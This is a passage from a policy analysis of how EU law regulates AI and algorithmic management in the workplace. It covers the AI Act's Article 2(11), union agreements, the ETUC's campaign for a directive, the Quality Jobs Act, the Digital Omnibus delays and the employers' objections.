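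The Danish agreement, Hilfr2, is more ambitious. The cleaning platform Hilfr signed it with 3F, Denmark's largest union. All Hilfr cleaners now count as employees, and the company takes full responsibility for algorithmic decisions, such as those that assign tasks or evaluate performance. It must explain and justify these decisions, and workers can contest them through Denmark's labour dispute system. Because cleaners rarely meet, the platform links to a "digital clubhouse" where they can get advice and elect representatives without the employer watching.

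Neither agreement relies on Article 2(11). The Italian one predates the Act, and employers have always been free to promise staff more than the law requires. The Belgian banking and insurance talks of 2024 did not rely on the clause either, but referred back to a national agreement of 1983. Under that agreement, an employer who invests in new technology with significant collective consequences must give written information and consult employee representatives on jobs, health and training. The agreement still gives workers a right that the AI Act does not.

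So far, the clause has been more useful in practice for protecting existing rules from challenge than for protecting new national laws that restrict how employers use AI. Only this clause can protect such new laws, but none of these examples shows it doing so.

Agreements on AI are also still rare. The Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, analysed 31 agreements from Europe's service sectors that mention AI and surveyed affiliates of the services union federation UNI Europa in 32 countries. According to Eurofound, 20% of the unions reported an agreement that addressed AI in a company or sector, while 42% were discussing or negotiating about it. The study appeared in 2024, before Article 2(11) applied, so it provides a baseline for measuring the clause's effect. In Spanish statistics for 2023, only 110 of 1,773 collective agreements dealt with the introduction of any new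 technology.

### Uneven protection and the cost for employers

Article 2(11) may mainly help workers who already have strong unions. Oosterwijk writes that joint decision-making on technology "hinges on the presence and strength" of unions. In *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, written for the International Labour Organization, Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) compared cases from several continents. They found that negotiations over AI achieved more where employers could not easily avoid them, for instance by outsourcing the work, where workers had institutional support for a collective voice, and where unions defended all workers, not only their core members.

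Defenders of the clause can reply that it covers laws as well as agreements, and a law also protects people in firms without a union. Spain's law does so only in part, because it requires employers to inform works councils but not individual workers. Cristofolini adds that unions and employers can write rules that suit a particular workplace better than any general law. But she also reports slow implementation of the 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation, in which the ETUC and the European employers' organisations asked employers themselves to assess the risks of AI. A joint report in 2023 recorded only a few measures on AI, in countries such as Austria, Croatia and Malta.

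The worry is justified, but it is a reason to seek protection beyond Article 2(11) while keeping the clause. Deleting it would put existing protection at risk in some countries and would not help workers in the others.

Employers, by contrast, are concerned about rules that differ between countries. A company with warehouses in six countries may have to switch off a function in one, negotiate over it in another and explain it to works councils in a third. Corporate groups like to run a single personnel system, as the *K GmbH* case illustrates, and adapting it to each country costs money. This is the fragmentation risk described in Recital 3.

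The clause limits that cost by keeping the rules for the product uniform. The vendor certifies its software once for the whole EU, and only the employer has to deal with national differences, as it already does with dismissal, working time and works councils. Some extra expense will remain. To remove it, the EU would have to cap protection, and countries with stronger rules would have to give them up. The directive that the ETUC wants would not do this either, since it would set minimum standards that member states could exceed.

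## The campaign for a separate law on AI at work since the Act was adopted

Article 2(11) of the AI Act allows member states to protect workers better than the Act does, whereas a directive would hold them all to a common minimum. In March 2025 the ETUC's Executive Committee renewed its 2022 call for such a directive in a resolution where it also found that the Act lacks protections specific to the workplace.

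The campaign's model was the Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 for people who find work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), the directive's rules on algorithmic management give them the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. These rules apply whether or not the software contains AI. In 2022 the ETUC had complained that the draft left out warehouses that manage their staff in much the same way. It later called the finished chapter on algorithmic management "a strong foundation" for a law covering all workplaces, but wanted lawmakers to clarify the scope so that every worker gets the minimum standard.

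The ETUC also wanted to go further than the model by letting workers and their representatives overturn decisions as well as contest them, and by preventing AI from processing personal or psychological data unrelated to work. However, the new resolution is milder on monitoring than the old one. In 2022 the ETUC wanted to forbid monitoring software unless the workers' side had agreed to it. In 2025 it neither repeated nor withdrew that demand, but asked for monitoring to be transparent and non-intrusive, and for employers to involve unions and leave room for "negotiated solutions".

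The directive is the first of seven subjects in the resolution, which also covers copyright, energy use, the pay of people who label training data, and liability for harm caused by AI. In February 2025 the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for such harm. The ETUC argued that without it, workers would find it harder to get redress for an accident, an unfair dismissal or a biased hiring decision, and that the blame might fall on whoever was operating the system.

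### Parliament's request for a directive

The European Parliament can ask the Commission to propose a law, but cannot normally propose one itself. In November 2025 its employment committee voted to make such a request by 41 to 6, with 4 abstentions. The committee wanted a person to make the final decision on hiring, dismissal, contract renewal, changes in pay and disciplinary action, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. Under its proposal, workers could ask for an explanation of any decision that software had made or supported, and employers would have to consult them when using software to decide on pay, evaluation, tasks or working time.

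The committee also wanted to ban employers from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, private communications and union activity. Together with the rule on dismissal, this ban would close the AI Act's gaps on automated dismissal and on inferring union membership. The request covers algorithmic tools in general, so it would also apply to a warehouse shift scheduler that follows fixed rules and uses no AI.

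It gives workers less power than the ETUC demanded, though. The ETUC wanted mandatory union involvement in choosing systems, but the committee's rapporteur, the Polish conservative Andrzej Buła, stressed that employers would have "the full right to choose the systems they use" and would face no reporting burdens. His assurance probably helps explain why so few members voted against.

The full Parliament adopted the request in December 2025, by what the ETUC called a large majority. In the ETUC's reaction, published by industriAll Europe, general secretary Esther Lynch took the vote to mean that "unregulated AI at work is not acceptable". "Unregulated" is an exaggeration, given the AI Act and the GDPR. Schömann was more precise, asking that employers inform and consult workers' representatives and that unions be able to shape the introduction of AI through collective bargaining. The ETUC also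 wanted the directive to include stronger competition rules and European technological sovereignty, which would be hard to fit into a law based on the treaty article on social policy.

The Commission had three months to say what it would do or why it refused. It replied in a letter to Parliament's President, according to the European Commission's *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026). By then it had already begun work on a broader proposal that could cover AI at work.

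### The Quality Jobs Act

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the Quality Jobs Act in her 2025 State of the Union speech. When the first consultation of unions and employers opened on 4 December 2025, Agence Europe reported that the Quality Jobs Act might be a package that included non-legislative measures rather than a single law. The ETUC's presentation of its demands, *Quality Jobs Act* (2025), had called for a dedicated directive on AI and algorithmic systems at work, and the ETUC (2026) again called for binding legislation in its formal reply of 28 January 2026.

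BusinessEurope, which represents employers at EU level, disagreed. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports BusinessEurope's view that jobs in Europe are generally good, and much better than in other regions of the world. The organisation also warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness and undermine social dialogue.

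The second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management as one of five areas, alongside health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. The Commission wanted to make automated decisions more transparent and "human-centred" and to protect employees from excessive monitoring. Pape adds that it wanted to support the use of AI at work and might simplify administrative duties, so the proposal could also benefit employers.

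The ETUC thought the Commission had identified the right problems but was too willing to settle for guidance. In the statement that industriAll Europe published, Lynch said that promising to enforce existing rules or raise awareness "just does not cut it". Angene (2026) noted in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, written for the law firm DLA Piper, that the legal form was still undecided in late August. This matters for the ETUC's campaign because a dispute over subcontracting could delay rules on AI if both were in a single directive, while a separate directive on AI could move faster but would also be easier to drop.

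By 7 December 2026 the Commission had not published the proposal. *Euroopassa tarvitaan panostuksia työn laatuun* (2026), from Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels, gave 15 December as the expected date. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report, gave the same date and reported that unions were already asking the Commission to rework the proposal. Until the Commission publishes the text, no one can compare its rules on algorithmic management with the ETUC's demands.

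The unions also divide their attention between AI and other issues. On 1 December, 800 workers from construction, food, hospitality, transport and logistics rallied outside the Commission's headquarters. The EFBWW, the European federation of building workers' unions, organised the rally with its counterparts for food and transport. Their main demands concerned subcontracting, labour intermediaries and inspections.

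Even a strong proposal would take years to take effect in workplaces. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. At that pace, a proposal made at the end of 2026 would give warehouse workers their new rights at the end of 2031.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed for workers

The EU was postponing parts of the AI Act while the ETUC campaigned for a new law. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025, as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. In early 2026, on the day Parliament adopted its position on the omnibus, Schömann called the Act "an important first step" that "did little" for workplaces. In the same ETUC statement, she warned that the omnibus could weaken the Act's few references to the workplace, and argued that this made the need for a dedicated law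 "even clearer".

Negotiators reached a deal in early May 2026. According to the European Parliament, the rules for high-risk systems in employment now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The employer's duty to inform workers was delayed too, so the AI Act does not require the warehouse company to announce its rating software if it introduces it in 2026. National law or a collective agreement may still require an announcement, as Spain's rule on algorithms does where there is a works council.

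Lawmakers justified the delay by saying that the technical standards showing providers how to comply were not ready, and that applying the rules without them would have created legal uncertainty. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative and one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, also said that Europe needed to support startups and make it easier to build AI.

The argument about standards is convincing for a provider who has to test a hiring tool for bias, but much less convincing for an employer's duty to inform workers. An employer needs no technical standard to tell its staff that software will rate them. It must know whether the software is high-risk, but Annex III already makes that clear for most hiring and rating tools. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for this one duty.

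The ETUC's statement of 8 May, reproduced by the Estonian union confederation EAKL in *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), concentrates instead on machinery. The omnibus took machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act, so manufacturers only have to follow the rules for their own sector. It also narrowed the term "safety component", which determines whether AI built into many other products is high-risk. The ETUC argued that the Act already had ways to avoid duplication and that the change would split up the EU's safety rules. Schömann said that key protections "cannot be thrown under the 'simplification' bulldozer". She mentioned the use of AI in management, but the statement does not address the postponed duty to inform.

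In August an ETUC article in Social Europe illustrated the danger with a forklift whose AI is supposed to detect people and brake. If it misses someone, the driver and the safety representative need to be able to find out why. The AI Act has rules on data quality, bias and cybersecurity for such systems, but the Machinery Regulation has no AI-specific equivalents yet. The Commission has until August 2028 to add them through a delegated act, which it adopts itself but to which Parliament and the Council can object. In the meantime manufacturers can follow standards written for the AI Act, but the ETUC pointed out that a standard cannot create a protection that is not in the law. The ETUC blamed the change on lobbying by parts of the machinery industry.

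The gap may be smaller than the ETUC suggests. Under the omnibus, the AI Act's rules for safety components in other products do not apply until 2 August 2028 either. If the Commission meets its deadline and copies the requirements faithfully, forklift drivers will be protected at about the same time as if machinery had stayed in the Act. The ETUC is right that nobody can yet be sure this will happen, and its demand for a timetable and union involvement is sensible.

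Its concern about the narrower definition is weaker, at least for the forklift. According to Parliament, a function that just assists the user or improves performance avoids automatic high-risk status only if its failure creates no risk to health or safety. An emergency brake would not meet that condition, but less obvious cases, such as software that advises a driver on speed, could cause disputes.

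### The employers' case for enforcing existing law first

Employers had set out their case against a new law in January 2025 at the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions and includes employers, unions and other groups. Twenty-two members tabled a counter-opinion, an amendment meant to replace the Committee's entire draft opinion on AI and workers. The EESC's *Pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2025) contains the counter-opinion.

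They wanted nothing to slow the spread of AI, first for economic reasons. From the pandemic to mid-2024, output per hour grew by 0.9% in the euro area and 6.7% in the United States, and in 2023 only 8% of EU companies used AI. They also cited a different result from the OECD survey that the ETUC often quotes. About 80% of workers who used AI said it had improved their performance, and 8% said it had made it worse. AI can also make work safer, for instance by warning of equipment failures or taking over dangerous tasks.

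The counter-opinion acknowledged fears about stress, surveillance and loss of autonomy. Its answer was social dialogue, including the 2020 framework agreement on digitalisation, together with laws that already exist:

- The GDPR requires companies to assess risky data processing and restricts fully automated decisions.
- The AI Act regulates hiring and rating software, and its Article 2(11) lets member states go further.
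- A 1989 directive obliges employers to assess risks to health and safety, whatever the technology.
- Under a 2002 directive, they must inform and consult staff about decisions that will probably change contracts or the organisation of work substantially.

The employers considered this sufficient. They regretted that von der Leyen had asked Roxana Mînzatu, the commissioner responsible for quality jobs, to prepare an initiative on algorithmic management and possibly a law on AI at work. They argued that changing the rules before anyone had applied them would deter investment and contradict the EU's promise to cut reporting duties by 25%. If the Commission acted anyway, they wanted it to enforce existing rules first and not to copy the Platform Work Directive, because most companies are not platforms.

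The employers' list of existing laws is better than the ETUC's campaign suggests. The 2002 directive in particular already gives many workers the right to consultation that the AI Act lacks, and it covers all software. But it applies only to companies with at least 50 employees or establishments with at least 20, depending on the country, and an employer can argue that switching on a new rating function is not a "substantial" change. The employers also overstate the GDPR when they write that it prohibits fully automated decisions in employment, since it allows them in some cases, such as when they are necessary for a contract.

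In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (2026), the labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano describe gaps in existing law. The Platform Work Directive protects only platform workers, and the AI Act does not cover tools that fall outside its definition of AI. A system can also comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts, because data protection law was not designed to protect working conditions. Aloisi and De Stefano want employers to assess risks before and during use, suspend harmful systems and remain responsible for software they buy. They also want bargaining over the design, since workers who hear about a system shortly before installation have no real influence.

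They say less about the 1989 and 2002 directives, which fill part of these gaps. If a simple scheduling program in the warehouse leaves no time for rest breaks, the employer must already assess the risk to health. But the directives do not entitle workers to an explanation of an individual decision or to have a person review it. This gap may affect many workplaces. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 Eurobarometer survey in which 42% of small, medium-sized and slightly larger companies said they already used AI or algorithmic management.

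The argument for enforcing existing law first has also become much weaker since January 2025. The AI Act was central to the employers' list, but its rules for hiring and rating software will not apply before December 2027, so seeing how the high-risk rules work would now mean waiting until 2028 or later. The employers had warned against changing the framework before anyone had applied it. Lawmakers have since done that, but to ease the burden on companies.

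The employers' objection to copying the Platform Work Directive is stronger. A platform organises its whole business through software, while a bakery may use one program to plan shifts, so the same paperwork would be a greater burden for the bakery. National rules under the directive are also so new that there is hardly any experience with them. The objection supports adapting the duties to the size of the firm and the effect of the software, but it does not justify giving a warehouse worker whom an algorithm rates all day fewer rights than a delivery rider.

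Both sides say they want dialogue, but they disagree about whether the law should require employers to engage in it. Aloisi and De Stefano cite the OECD experiment in three German firms as showing that consultation preserved productivity gains while improving job quality. This slightly overstates the result, because the experiment was a simulation in which participants judged the effects themselves. It does undermine the idea that consultation must reduce productivity, but it does not show whether employers would listen to workers without a legal obligation.
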